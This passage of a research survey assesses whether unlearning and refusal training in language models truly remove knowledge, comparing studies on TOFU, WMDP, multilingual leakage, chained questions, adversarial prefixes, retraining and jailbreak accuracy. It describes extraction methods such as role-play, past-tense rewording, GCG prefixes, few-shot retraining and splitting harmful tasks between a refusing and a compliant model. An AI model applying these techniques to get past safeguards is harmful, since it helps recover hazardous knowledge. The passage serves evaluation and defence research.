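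The test can detect few leaks, since even the original model gave the exact answer only 9% of the time. Some of the prompts are also poorly suited to drawing out the answer. Two of the three clue prompts remove the last quarter of the question, so a model would naturally fill the blank by finishing the question. The indirect prompts are about the author in general, so a good reply might never mention the fact being tested.

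In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on the same benchmark. They unlearned two TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B, which gave 40 test questions, and had a second language model write prompts and revise the ones that failed. The eight types of prompt included role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing and text for the model to continue. A judge scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1, and a prompt succeeded if its reply scored above 0.2.

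The attack success rate, averaged over the eight types, was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for the related method AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. It was 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Multiple choice was the least successful format for every method, at 45% to 70%, while fairly direct requests reached 77.5% to 82.5%. By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that multiple choice was the hardest format to suppress for famous people.

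NPO thus appears to leave 83% of what the model could reveal in one study (72.8/87.5) and none of it in the other. Different prompts and numbers of authors may explain part of this gap, but scoring probably explains more. Exact matching misses many correct replies, and the judge used by Gupta and colleagues accepted some wrong ones, such as a confident answer that gave an author's parents the wrong professions. They report no result for a model that was never trained on the authors, so it is unknown how much of the 72.8% is real knowledge.

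In the same study, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on TOFU's own measure of forgetting, which has a maximum of 1. The measure uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with a model never trained on the authors. With only 40 questions, the test can easily miss a real difference between the two, so a high score is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

### Facts that survive in another language

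When a model fails to answer in one language, the fact may still be available in another. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose a measure of this called the *knowledge persistence score*:

1. Choose a base language and collect the forget-set questions that the unlearned model gets wrong in it.
2. Put the same questions in a second language and record the share it gets right.
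3. Repeat for each of the other languages and take the average.

A score of 0 means that every fact missing in the base language is missing in the others as well.

Researchers invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each and translated everything into nine other languages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the facts in eight of the ten languages, then used the same eight for unlearning. They kept Afrikaans and Spanish for testing only, so anything the model knew about the invented people in those two languages must have spread from the others. To score a reply, they translated it into English and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether it meant the same as the true answer.

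These are the scores after NPO with Bengali as the base language:

| Share of facts to forget | In the seven other training languages | In Afrikaans and Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The middle row shows that, of the facts the model could not give in Bengali, it could still give an average of 41% in each of the other training languages. A user who tried all seven would recover at least 41%, and possibly far more if different languages revealed different facts.

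The model may not have known some of the facts missing in Bengali even before unlearning, because the score does not require that it once knew them in the base language. This may be why English scores are lower, at 0.07, 0.17 and 0.17 in the other training languages. English is probably the model's strongest language, so a wrong answer in English is better evidence that the fact is gone.

The leaks are real despite that problem, since a correct answer in Chinese or German is a failure of unlearning regardless of what happens in Bengali. The unlearning had included those languages, so a simple gap in coverage doesn't explain the failure. More likely, NPO removed the facts less completely when it had more of them to remove.

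The model probably knew the facts less well in Afrikaans and Spanish to begin with, so its lower scores there don't show that unlearning works better in languages it left out. Hwang and colleagues also measured how well the model's answers separate the facts it should forget from those it should keep, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. After NPO had removed 1% of the facts, the score was 0.91 in the training languages and 0.66 in Afrikaans and Spanish. They conclude that unlearning is harder in the languages left out. But if the model answers questions about both groups of facts badly in Afrikaans, its answers will separate them poorly however well unlearning worked.

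Gupta and colleagues report much less leakage between languages. They translated their 40 questions into seven languages and rejected one poor translation, which left 279 questions for each of the four unlearned models. They counted 33 of the 1,116 replies (2.95%) as leaks. The rate for every method was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and 2.5% in Chinese. In French it was 2.5% for three methods and 5% for SimNPO. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

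The scoring alone could produce much of this pattern. A reply counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Mirela Oostkamp was born in Trieste" and a model replies in German that she was born in Graz ("Mirela Oostkamp wurde in Graz geboren"). The answer is wrong, but three of the six words match, so it scores 0.5. A correct answer in Japanese script would share no words with the reference and score 0.

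Gupta and colleagues do not say whether they translated the reference answers. Even if they did, word overlap is unreliable for Japanese and Chinese, which put no spaces between words, and some scoring software discards non-Latin characters. The zero scores in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are therefore not evidence that the facts were gone from the model.

The near-identical rates are another reason for doubt. NPO, AltPO and RMU have the same rate in all seven languages, and SimNPO differs by a single reply in French. Yet the four methods alter a model in different ways, and under the English prompts they did not leak the same facts, with correlations between their leakage scores ranging from −0.02 to 0.29. Most likely, the same few questions passed the threshold every time, perhaps because their answers are short and consist largely of the author's name. Gupta and colleagues could test this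 by listing the questions behind the 33 leaks and putting them to a model that was never trained on the authors.

The two studies report different overall figures but roughly agree where their conditions are closest, when NPO is used to remove 1% of the facts. Hwang and colleagues' persistence scores average 0.10 for the two languages left out of training, and Gupta and colleagues found leaks in 10% of German replies and 5% of Spanish ones. The much higher scores come from larger forget sets and from languages in which the model had learned the facts directly. Neither study tested hazardous knowledge, and both used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

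### Removed facts as a middle step

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn that Oostkamp was born in Trieste, and a user asks which sea her home town is on. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the model for writing "Trieste" in answer to questions about her. But the correct answer to this question is "the Adriatic", which was not in the forget set. If the model's earlier layers still connect her with Trieste, its later layers can use that link to produce the answer.

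*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests how often unlearned facts resurface when a model is asked indirectly, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. To make a chained question, its pipeline joins two facts and leaves out the link between them. For example, it joins a person's country of citizenship with the continent that country is in, and a language model writes a question about the continent without naming the country. Another model then checks that the question splits back into the two original facts and has only one answer.

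Most earlier tests used only simple chains like this one. The benchmark adds five other structures. The table shows what share of its original accuracy Llama-3.1-8B kept after each of three unlearning methods, calculated from the paper's forgetting scores.

| What the question requires | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the fact directly | 28% | 28% | 78% |
| Following a chain of two facts | 17% | 39% | 67% |
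| Applying a general rule to a case | 23% | 37% | 93% |
| Recognising someone under another name | 31% | 40% | 18% |
| Finding what several people share | 25% | 56% | 12% |
| Ruling out the other candidates | 67% | 69% | 19% |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 11% | 73% | 89% |

The question structure that recovers the most knowledge varies by unlearning method. Questions that involve ruling out candidates recover the most after gradient ascent and close to the most after NPO, but very little after RMU. Simple chained questions don't reliably recover more than direct ones. Across the benchmark's three models and six methods, models kept a larger share of their accuracy on simple chains than on direct questions in 10 of 18 cases, about what chance would give. But in 17 of the 18, they kept more on at least one of the six structures than on direct questions. A user who tries several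 structures would therefore usually recover more than one who only asks directly, although some of that advantage comes from having more tries.

Some of these apparent leaks may not reflect retained knowledge. The scores aren't corrected for guessing, and a question about continents has only a few possible answers. A question that rules out most of the candidates may also give away the answer. Another unlearning method, Attention-Shifting, raised Llama's accuracy on the questions about general rules by 55%. Since unlearning can't restore knowledge, this suggests that some of the variation between structures is noise or an effect of the format.

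The benchmark also includes methods for recovering answers to questions a model has failed. One method repeats the key words, which any user can do. On Llama, this recovered answers to 59% of the direct questions and 60% of the chained ones that RMU had suppressed. After gradient ascent, the figures were 52% and 63%. The method recovered a larger share of chained questions than direct ones in 12 of 18 cases, often by only a few percentage points.

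A chain can also work in the other direction, when a user pieces the removed fact together from related ones. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It still says that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, so the user can work out the rest. They measure the risk in three steps:

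1. Start from the subject of the removed fact and ask the unlearned model about possible related facts, taken from a public database such as Wikidata. The model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown".
2. Keep each fact that the model affirms with enough confidence, and repeat the process from the people, places or things it mentions, up to a fixed number of links.
3. Give the resulting network of facts to a strong language model, which judges how far the removed fact follows from it.

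The second step is to calculate the entropy of the three answers, −Σ p·log₂ p, and keep a fact if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and the other two answers 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 and the fact is kept. At 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy is 1.37 and the fact is dropped.

Wei and colleagues found that related facts can greatly reduce the effect of unlearning, even when the model no longer gives the removed fact in answer to direct questions. Related facts in which the model had little confidence also contributed. The researchers used a judge to decide whether the removed fact could be inferred, and report that its decisions agreed closely with those of human experts. But a judge with background knowledge, such as that Mount Fuji is a volcano, may make the inference more easily than a user without it.

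The two kinds of chain call for different remedies. If a model reaches the Adriatic by way of Trieste, it is still using the removed fact, so the unlearning method has failed. But a user can infer from Mount Fuji's crater that it is a volcano even if the model has lost that fact completely. Preventing that inference would also require removing true, harmless facts about craters, a drawback the assembly view predicts.

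### The same method on different knowledge

RMU and NPO appear in most of these studies, and neither one holds up everywhere. The table keeps the kinds of knowledge apart.

| Method | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Invented people | Wikidata and Harry Potter facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | About 30% on biology questions, with little change in other wordings | Close to a model that never knew, by exact answers; 84% attack success, by a lenient judge | Keeps 78% of accuracy on direct questions and 12% to 93% on chained ones |
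| NPO | 28% on cybersecurity questions in the standard format | No exact answers in five types of question; 73% attack success, by a lenient judge; some facts survive in other languages | Keeps 28% on direct questions and 37% to 73% on chained ones |
| ELM | About 30% on biology questions, but 57% with irrelevant Hindi text | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cascade | 24% on cybersecurity questions in the standard format | Almost no exact answers, but some text remains extractable | Not tested |

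NPO damaged the model's general knowledge about as much as its cybersecurity knowledge, so the model's low score on hazardous questions doesn't show that NPO can remove a chosen subject. Yu and colleagues also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. By the retained-share formula, NPO left the model with 17% of its cybersecurity knowledge and 18% of its general knowledge. RMU left 37% of the cybersecurity knowledge and 97% of the general knowledge.

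RMU's results vary most with the kind of knowledge. On WMDP biology it held up when questions were reworded, but on Llama-3.1-8B it barely changed answers to direct questions about individual facts. One possible reason is that RMU scrambles a model's activations on text from a whole field. Biology papers differ from ordinary text in vocabulary and style, but a fact about a person uses the same everyday language as the facts the model must keep, so RMU has less to distinguish it by. The studies also used different models and settings, which could explain some of the difference, and none of them compared the two kinds of knowledge in the same model.

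Unlearning matters most for hazardous knowledge, where it has been tested most narrowly. Jang and colleagues varied the wording but always supplied the answer options, and Yu and colleagues used only the standard multiple-choice format on WMDP. Results on invented authors can't replace broader tests, because a model that loses a few hundred sentences learned in one round of fine-tuning might still retain a subject covered in thousands of training documents.

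## Whether the reported leaks are real and useful answers

Software or another language model counted most of the leaks described so far, and either can count a leak when the tested model lacks the knowledge. The test itself may have supplied the answer, or the reply may sound harmful but be wrong.

### Tests that supply the knowledge

Someone with access to a model's weights can search for a string of tokens that brings back unlearned answers when placed before a question. One such method, Enhanced GCG, tunes a single 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions, then tries it on the rest. Łucki and colleagues (2024) used it to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues ask whether the prefix itself could have contained the answers.

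By the paper's estimate, the 100-token prefix had room to encode the correct answers itself. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix can hold up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Identifying the right option out of four for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4, or 1,430 bits.

A search that sees fewer than ten questions has no direct way to learn the answers to the others, even if its result has room to store them. It might still pick up some information indirectly, because it pushes the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model.

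Feng and colleagues therefore tried to produce the effect on purpose. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test questions until it overfitted, then tuned a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they added the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They concluded that a prefix can inject knowledge.

This experiment doesn't rule out that the prefix may instead have made a weak model better at multiple choice in general, so that its answers reflected more of the biology knowledge it already had. Testing the same prefix on questions from an unrelated subject would help, since biology knowledge could not explain a gain there.

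Retraining raises the same problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 had no information about these people, so the improvement must have come from patterns in how the questions or their wrong options were constructed.

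In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) include a control that can measure how much of a recovery comes from the retraining. They were testing their own unlearning method, which mainly lowers the probability of the least predictable words in a forget-set text. They retrained several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 TOFU question-answer pairs in the forget set, and did the same to a model that had never seen any of them. They then measured the average probability each model gave to the true answers.

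| Model before retraining | Rise in probability of the true answers |
| --- | --- |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.05 |
| Unlearned with SHRED | 0.15 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.47 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.67 |

The 40 examples alone account for a rise of about 0.05, which is only a tenth of the recovery after NPO and an even smaller share after RMU. Most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the models after unlearning. However, the NPO and RMU models started this test near zero but score 0.29 and 0.82 in the paper's main comparison, so the retraining test must have used different settings.

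Łucki and colleagues also retrained an RMU model on only five examples from the retain set, the material the model was allowed to keep. Its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original model. Its share of the original's above-chance accuracy therefore rose from about 12% to about 95%. Injection can hardly explain this, because five such examples can't teach a field of biology. Feng and colleagues accept the recovery as a sign of weak unlearning.

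### Scoring the letter or the answer

WMDP's standard score looks only at letters, and Feng and colleagues show that much of an apparent recovery can depend on this choice. They compare two ways of reading a model's answer to a question q with options a₁ to a₄:

- **By letter:** choose the letter ℓ from A, B, C and D with the highest P(ℓ | q and the four options).
- **By text:** choose the option a with the highest (1/|a|) · log P(a | q), where |a| is its length in tokens.

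Dividing by length keeps long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. Suppose a model gives "Porto" a probability of 0.3 as a single token, and splits "Trieste" into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. Porto is more likely overall (0.3 against 0.18), but Trieste has the higher average log probability (−0.86 against −1.20), so the text method picks Trieste.

The letter method shows the model all four options, while the text method scores each option after the question alone. A gap between the two scores may therefore come from the form of the answer or from whether the model saw the full list of options.

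After retraining, unlearned models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored by answer letter but not when scored by answer text. The difference was clearest for NPO. Results were similar with an Enhanced GCG prefix, where accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked the model's open-ended replies.

If the replies really were free text, 26.3% correct would be a substantial leak, because that score is close to chance only when each question has four answer options. The useful comparison is with the original model and the unlearned model without the prefix, both answering in the same open format.

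Even letter scores can be strict or lenient. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues added a few optimised tokens to each of 100 questions per WMDP subject and scored the results in three ways: whether the right letter ranked above the other three letters (lenient), whether it ranked above every other token in the vocabulary (strict), and whether the model wrote out the right answer. The models unlearned with RMU and NPO scored only slightly below the original model on the lenient measure, but far below it on the strict one. On written answers, the RMU model succeeded less often than the original, and the NPO model succeeded more often.

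NPO probably did not add knowledge of biology. By a second measure from the same study, both NPO and RMU made biology answers harder to extract. This measure, the *adversarial compression ratio*, divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. The median ratio for biology answers was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for the NPO model and 1.25 for the RMU model. Feng and colleagues treat a high ratio as strong evidence that a model holds the information, and a low one as inconclusive.

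Scoring a model on the letter it picks can thus overstate what it could tell a user, and telling Llama to reply with only a letter also removes most of its refusals. Scoring the words of an answer can also be unreliable, as the word-overlap scores were in the seven-language TOFU test.

### What the options give away

A model can also use the list of options to reach an answer it could not have given without them. If it can rule out two of four options, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 50%. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured this effect in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* by giving 27 language models the same questions with and without options. The questions came from 15 benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and economics.

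Some gain is inevitable. If a model answers a share f of open questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score with k options is f + (1 − f)/k. Raman and colleagues call anything above this *exploitation*:

E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − f · (k − 1)/k

A model that answers 40% of questions correctly without answer options should score 55% with four options if it guesses on the rest. If it scores 70%, E, the excess over that expected score, is 15 percentage points.

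Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model gained more than guessing could explain. Models trained to reason at length were generally the best at using the options. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, beat chance even without the question. It did so by 13 points when given only the options, presumably because wrong options often look different from right ones.

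Among reasoning models, working out an answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them. Eliminating wrong options seems to matter more. When the researchers sometimes replaced the right answer with a statement that no other option was correct, most models did worse, typically by 2 to 15 points. Harder wrong options did not reliably prevent this kind of guessing, since models could still beat chance from the options alone on a ten-option benchmark.

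This probably undermines the leaks found with WMDP less than the 30 to 40 points suggest. Many of the benchmark questions are calculations, where a model can check each option against the problem, whereas many WMDP questions ask for facts. The largest gains also required reasoning after seeing the options, but the usual WMDP score takes the first letter with no reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that, for models without special reasoning training, multiple choice remained a good guide if the model reasoned before seeing the options.

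The answer options also stay the same before and after unlearning, so they can't explain why a reworded prompt raises the score, but they can change the measured size of the leak. Suppose a model with no knowledge of biology could score 35% on WMDP from the options alone. If we use 35% instead of 25% as chance, the retained share for the ELM model with irrelevant Hindi text falls from 78% to 71%, which is still a large leak. However, the model's 30% on the plain questions would no longer suggest that it knew anything.

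Answering by elimination may also draw on real knowledge. A model that has lost Mirela Oostkamp's birthplace but retains the fact that she is Italian can pick Trieste as the only Italian city in a list with Bergen, Porto and Graz. The test overstates what the model retains about her birthplace, but her nationality has leaked.

### Questions outside the forget set

A correct, unaided answer does not necessarily show that unlearned knowledge came back, because the unlearning may never have covered the knowledge needed to answer. Hu, Rostami and colleagues suspected such a gap when SHRED lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points. They compared the questions with the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning.

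For each question, they searched the texts for every word of seven or more characters in the correct answer, except very common words. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. They treat 46.1% as an upper limit on the share of cybersecurity questions whose answers the texts could have taught.

Of the five matches inspected between questions and text, four were coincidences in which the same word had unrelated meanings. For example, "address" meant a location in memory in the question but a network card's identifier in the text. Another question asked for the output of a program, which requires calculation rather than recall. Only one match was genuine, and the text covered a similar case rather than the answer itself.

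From this they estimate that the texts teach roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very uncertain. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, which is below their range, and the five cases were the first five matches, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The share of questions taught could also be higher than 46.1%, because the search misses synonyms and any answer made of short words or abbreviations.

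The researchers also had a reason to look for faults in the benchmark, since their method did badly on it. But the basic mismatch seems real for cybersecurity. If the relevant fact was never in the forget set, a correct answer there shows that unlearning failed to spread beyond those texts to the rest of the field, not that a fact the method had worked on was only suppressed.

A developer worried about misuse may not care whether the unlearning texts covered a particular question. Li and colleagues meant RMU to remove a whole field from limited samples, so a question outside the texts is a fair test of it. Hu, Rostami and colleagues agree that WMDP remains useful for measuring whether a model has hazardous abilities. They add that a method can get a low score by disrupting everything near the subject, including knowledge the texts never contained. Keyword matches between the questions and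 the texts are far more common for biology, so the mismatch is a weaker objection to the leaks found there.

### When prompts recover nothing

Some attempts to draw out unlearned knowledge fail. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. They then tried several ways to recover the material.

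| Attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 78.90% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03% |
| A fixed jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| Retraining on the forget set | 78.21% |

An accuracy of exactly zero is suspicious, because a model that had merely lost some abstracts should still predict many of their ordinary words. This casts doubt on the table's apparent implication that rewording is harmless and that developers need to worry only about someone who can retrain the model.

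The comparison doesn't include this model's results on other material, but Xu and colleagues report such results for very similar models. With the same 100 requests and a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on material the model should have kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero. With a higher learning rate, accuracy on the retained material also fell to zero. Xu and colleagues class the damage to the tested model as catastrophic, though reversible.

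The prompts failed on a model that could hardly do anything. This is good evidence that rewording can't repair a broken model, but little evidence of how the prompts would work on a model that developers might release. On less damaged models, adding irrelevant text and repeating key words did bring answers back.

Retraining on an equal amount of unrelated data restored forget-set accuracy to 65.66%, but this does not necessarily show that hidden knowledge returned. If this accuracy measures how well the model predicts the next token, much of the rise may come from the model regaining ordinary language skills. Testing a model that had never seen the abstracts would show how much, but the comparison does not include one.

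Xu and colleagues produced models that would suit a fairer test. One method, which changes only the most influential weights, cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8% and retained accuracy from 65.5% to 51.4%. Retraining the resulting model on unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues did not report trying the prompts on this model.

### Accuracy when a prompt gets past a refusal

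The main question about leaks that get past refusal training is whether the answers are useful. *StrongREJECT* (Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to check this. Its judge scored replies for how specific and convincing they were, and many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than the answer to an ordinary prompt. The researchers also found that applying jailbreak techniques to MMLU questions lowered accuracy.

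A false answer can be convincing, and a judge unfamiliar with the subject may not notice the error. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then tried eight kinds of attack. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters refused over 99% of mathematics questions when instructed to, so the attacks had a real refusal to overcome.

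Researchers could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded arithmetic problems to mention dangerous objects, such as adding one bomb to another. The model refused 92.8% of these. To check that the odd wording wasn't the problem, they also wrote matching versions with unicorns and other harmless but unusual things, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

They define the *jailbreak tax* as the share of accuracy lost:

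tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) / original accuracy

Suppose a model without the refusal gets 90 out of 100 problems right. The refusing version, when jailbroken, answers 80 of them and gets 36 right. Its accuracy on answered problems is 45%, half the original 90%, so the tax is 50%. The attack success rate is 80% if any answer counts as a success, but the user gets 40% as many correct answers as before (36 instead of 90).

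The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks that got past refusals about equally well. Filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only slightly. Using another language model to rewrite the request, for example as role-play or a fictional scenario, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, so a model that normally solves 90% of problems would solve about 7%.

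Past-tense rewording also relies on a language model to rewrite the request, so it might also make the answers less accurate. But changing the tense alters a request much less than turning it into an elaborate fictional scenario, and mathematics problems may be unusually sensitive to rewriting because one lost number ruins the answer. Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this problem in some attacks by telling the rewriting model not to change the core of the question.

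The attacks that cause almost no loss of accuracy matter more for judging the safeguard. Some prompts restored nearly all of the model's original accuracy, so the refusal had left the ability intact, as the suppression view holds. Where accuracy fell sharply, the prompts caused the loss, and a determined user can switch to better ones.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures the jailbreak tax on newer models and finds that it shrinks substantially as models become more capable. One attack had almost no tax. The large capability losses measured in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how useful a jailbroken current model's answers would be.

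### A laboratory trial with novices

Accurate text may still not help anyone do anything. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices had either a language model or only the internet. The success rate was 5.2% with a model and 6.6% with only the internet.

These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for the effect of having a model runs from about 9 percentage points worse to about 6 points better. The results show no sign that the models helped, but they are also consistent with the models nearly doubling the success rate.

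Getting a correct answer from a model is several steps away from producing a result in a laboratory. Tests such as WMDP measure only whether the model answers correctly, so a leak rate doesn't translate directly into a rate of misuse.

The trial cannot show that leaked text is harmless. It compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so it did not isolate the effect of the particular answers a safeguard is meant to block. Beginners may have failed because they lacked practical skill. If so, even perfect instructions would have helped them little, but might still help someone with training. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

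### When a leak counts as evidence

For a leak to show that a model retained knowledge despite unlearning, the test should meet these conditions:

- A model that never had the knowledge does much worse on the same test. Where no such model exists, the tester at least measures how far the options alone can take a model.
- The prompt or retraining data does not contain the answer or hints that point to it.
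- The result does not depend entirely on comparing four letters, and the model can also produce the answer in words.
- The forget set covered the fact. If it did not, the leak shows only that unlearning failed to spread.

A model can answer an indirect question without giving usable knowledge. To establish that the knowledge is usable, someone with an answer key or expertise has to check the answers and compare them with the original model's answers without the safeguard. The answers should also go beyond what the user typed in or could easily have looked up.

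The ELM model's answers after irrelevant Hindi text are strong evidence that it retained the knowledge but weak evidence that the knowledge was usable, because every question was multiple choice. GPT-4o clearly had the knowledge and wrote full replies to past-tense questions, but the judges disagreed about how many replies were harmful, and none of them had an answer key.

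## Whether answers to harmless-looking subtasks add up to a refused answer

A request phrased in the past tense or as a story can still ask for something the model should refuse, and a better refusal policy would prevent a harmful reply. Decomposition is different because the user asks only for subtasks and then combines the answers. If every subtask is harmless, a correct policy allows each one, so the model can correctly answer every request and still help with a task it would refuse if asked directly.

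Some jailbreaks also use several pieces or messages, for example to break up a forbidden word or to lead the model towards a forbidden reply over a long conversation. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model must still write the forbidden reply in these cases, so an output filter could block it. Decomposition may produce no such reply. Chained questions about unlearned facts also differ from decomposition, because the model combines the facts itself.

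### How much a user can infer

Glukhov and colleagues call someone who wants a forbidden output a *security adversary*, and someone who wants to work out forbidden knowledge an *inferential adversary*. A security adversary either gets the output or doesn't, but an inferential adversary can make partial progress. To measure that progress, they define *impermissible information leakage*:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

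Here p_before is the probability the adversary assigns to the correct answer before asking the model anything, and p_after is the probability after reading the replies. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p_after makes the second rise count 100 times as much. Replies that convince the adversary of a wrong answer don't count as leakage.

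Suppose Mirela Oostkamp's friends are planning a surprise party and use a language model to answer guests' questions. The model refuses to tell her the venue. She knows of 48 possible venues, thinks they are equally likely, and asks the model four practical questions.

| Question | Reply | Venues left | Chance of the right venue | Leakage so far, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 48 | 2% | 0 |
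| Should guests bring a coat? | Yes, part of the evening is outdoors | 12 | 8% | 0.17 |
| How far is the walk from the station? | About ten minutes | 4 | 25% | 0.90 |
| Is there a car park? | No | 2 | 50% | 2.29 |
| Is there a piano? | Yes | 1 | 100% | 5.58 |

Any guest might ask these questions, and no reply names the venue. The reply about coats rules out 36 venues but adds only 0.17 bits of leakage, because Oostkamp is still far from certain. The reply about the piano rules out one venue and adds 3.29 bits. How much a reply leaks therefore depends on what the user already knows, so scoring each reply separately can miss the leakage.

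Oostkamp also supplies much of the information herself. She has the list of venues and knows which ones have a garden, a car park or a piano. Without that information, she would learn very little from the same replies.

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged. A small chat model sent subquestions to a larger model, then chose an answer. The filter checked the messages in both directions. They compared this method with PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another.

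With Mistral-7B as the small model, mean leakage on biology was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.59 for decomposition and 0.28 for PAIR. Decomposition also leaked more on chemistry, though with Mistral the difference was not statistically significant.

These numbers are hard to interpret. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to about 81% on a four-option question would score 0.95, but a few very large gains could produce the same average. The choice of questions also put PAIR at a disadvantage, because it had to get a clear answer to a question the filter already classified as unsafe.

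### The cost of limiting inference

A developer who wants to prevent this kind of inference has to limit the leakage itself. Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee that the expected leakage stays below a limit, ε, for any harmful question on a list, any adversary in a given class and any set of k requests. They describe one method that meets it, called randomised response. The model gives its real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply:

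t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one unfiltered reply), up to a maximum of 1

If the most revealing reply leaks 2 bits and the developer allows 0.5, then t is 0.25 and honest users get an answer only a quarter of the time. If the developer instead allows 0.5 bits in total over four requests, then in the simplest case, where the leakage from separate replies adds up, each reply can leak only 0.125 bits and t falls to 1/16.

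A better method might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any method that meets the guarantee, an honest user can learn much from a reply only if it is about something sufficiently different from what the adversary wants to know. A party guest asking about coats would learn little, though one asking for gift ideas might learn more. For hazardous biology, students and researchers in nearby fields would presumably lose the most.

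To apply the guarantee, a developer would have to list the harmful questions and bound what adversaries already believe, which is hardly possible for a model open to the public. The proof is therefore less useful for choosing a filter's settings than as a warning that no filter can block all inference without making the model less helpful.

### Combining a capable model with a willing one

The theory describes one user questioning one model. In 2024, Jones and colleagues tested splitting tasks between a capable model that refuses misuse and a weaker one that usually complies. One test used 300 coding tasks, each requiring a working program with a specified security flaw.

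Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, succeeded on none of the tasks alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded on 2% of the tasks in a single attempt and 3% when the tasks were split up and it did every part itself. Together, the two models succeeded on 43%. Claude 3 Opus would have received a perfect score on a safety test that examined it alone, even though its help made most of the combined successes possible.

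That pair had the largest gain. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. The gain from adding a capable model therefore depends heavily on which weaker model the user has.

GPT-4 judged the programs, and another language model had written the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. But Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with image generators, labelling the results by hand without knowing how each image was made. The success rate for explicit images of people in unrealistic settings was 2% with the weaker generator alone, 0% with the more capable one alone and 30% with both.

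Success mostly rose with a more capable model in either role. All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are of historical interest, but comparing the pair with each model working alone is still a good design.

### Questions beyond the weaker model

If the weaker model can do the task alone, the capable model adds nothing. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore define *misuse uplift* as

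uplift = success rate with the capable model − success rate of the weaker model alone

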